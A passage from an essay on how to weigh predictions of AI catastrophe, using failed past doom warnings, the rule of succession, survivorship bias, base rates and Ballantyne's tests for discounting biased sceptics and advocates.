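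These seven predictions did not all fail in the same way. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* popularized the idea that mass starvation and collapse would come in the 1970s, which didn't happen. Baldwin was partly right. The bombers came, and the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population by Palladium's estimate, but civilization survived. The predictions about fallout and nuclear winter concern what would follow a large nuclear war. Nobody has fought one, so the lack of a nuclear winter isn't evidence against that prediction, although faults in the climate models could be.

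Palladium credits the improvement in pollution to air scrubbers, waste treatment and replacements for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, many of which governments required. A warning that leads people to remove a danger can look false afterwards. But believers can always claim to have prevented a disaster, so they should have to point to a specific change, such as a law or a chemical that factories stopped using.

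Even if all seven count as failures, they don't make the next warning almost certainly false. A simple formula for estimating the chance of success after *n* attempts with *k* successes is

chance of success = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Seven failures and no successes give an estimate of 1/9, or about 11%. A hundred failures give about 1%. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the warnings are alike and that we knew nothing about their success rate beforehand. Someone with a good physical reason to think a prediction absurd can justify a much lower estimate, but that estimate depends mainly on the physical reason, and the list of failures adds little.

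A record of failed extinction warnings is even less informative because only survivors can look back on one. If a thousand civilizations each faced ten dangers, with a 10% chance of extinction from each, about 349 would survive all ten, and their historians would see ten warnings that came to nothing. If none of the dangers had been real, all thousand civilizations would have survived with the same record. The historians couldn't tell from the record alone which case they were in. Philosophers disagree about whether having survived is itself evidence that the dangers were small.

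Survivorship doesn't excuse most of the failed predictions on Palladium's list, because the predicted disasters would have left survivors. Baldwin even expected survivors to argue about whom to blame. If civilization often came close to collapse, we would expect history to contain more collapses, so the record gives some reassurance about disasters short of extinction. Survivorship also doesn't excuse failed predictions of when superintelligence would arrive, unless its arrival would have killed everyone.

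A base rate is how often claims of a certain kind turn out true, and it provides a starting estimate when nothing more specific is known. If the base rate is 1%, three independent measurements, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, raise the estimate to about 6%, then 27%, then 69%. If it is one in a million, the same three measurements raise the estimate only to about 0.02%. Much of the disagreement over this argument is therefore about the starting estimate, and a list of failed claims is far too short to justify one in a million.

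Nuclear weapons show how specific evidence can outweigh a base rate. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms, and by the next day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. No single bomb had ever destroyed a city, so history gave no reason to expect one. In 1939 physicists found that a uranium atom releases more than one neutron when it splits, enough in principle for each split to cause others. Earlier superweapons that had disappointed their inventors had almost no bearing on that result.

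AI systems can now complete longer coding tasks and produce new mathematical proofs, which is reason to expect more powerful systems regardless of how earlier prophecies turned out. This progress is much weaker evidence for giving extinction a higher probability than the base rate for such predictions.

### Discounting those who dismiss the risk

Many people who dismiss the danger also have something to gain. An investor in AI companies may lose money if governments restrict them, a politician may be counting on an AI boom, and a professor known for years as a sceptic has a reputation to protect. When the habitual doubter in the table says "not soon", the estimate falls only from 10% to 8%. If someone would deny the danger whatever the evidence, their denial doesn't lower the estimate at all. A reader who discovers that a trusted sceptic would do this should undo any reduction based on the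 sceptic's opinion, but shouldn't treat the sceptic's motives as evidence that superintelligence is near.

Company leaders' statements about danger should be discounted separately from their statements about dates. Their warnings look credible because a warning could invite regulation, but it can also advertise how powerful a product is, or build support for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. When a leader's motives could bias a statement in either direction, a reader can't simply correct for them in one direction and should give the statement little weight.

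Ballantyne offers a test for when to discount someone's opinion. At a school music contest, the man next to you says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. Being a father tends to bias such judgements, so you can discount what he says. But you should hesitate if he is also a professional judge trained to avoid this bias, and you need to look for facts like that before discounting him. Applied to AI, this means checking whether a safety advocate or an investor has a good forecasting record or has published their reasoning before dismissing either.

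Ballantyne also describes a shortcut that fails the test. A critic who is sure that superintelligence isn't near concludes that the people who disagree are mistaken and, since they are clever and well informed, that bias must be the cause. Believers can reason the same way about sceptics, and anyone who accepts this reasoning never has to change their mind.

*AI Risk Skepticism*, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), comes close to this from the side of safety advocates. It sorts sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and aims to reveal the critics' motivations, though Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy later say they cannot judge whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive. Their replies to the arguments are more useful. For example, they answer people who say that superintelligence is centuries away by saying that finding ways to make it safe could take even longer, and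 a reader can assess that answer without knowing anyone's motives.

People are poor judges of which side is biased, because they see bias in others much more readily than in themselves. Ballantyne cites a study of American and Canadian students in which opponents of the invasion of Iraq thought the US president was more self-interested than supporters did. People also tend to check themselves for bias by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her even if they are nonsense, so she needs an instrument to find out whether she can trust them.

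A scored record of past predictions is probably the closest thing forecasters have to that instrument, and readers can keep one too. People often try arguing against their own view instead, but Ballantyne warns that this can leave them more convinced they were right. He concludes that people can justifiably dismiss their opponents as biased less often than they would like, and that they should hold many controversial views with less confidence. This applies both to readers who are sure that the safety advocates are a cult and to those who are sure that the sceptics are paid by industry.

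Readers can at least decide how far to trust a safety advocate and an AI investor before hearing their predictions. If each would make the same prediction whatever the evidence, the reader in the example is still at 10% after listening to them and is at 40% after checking the measurement.
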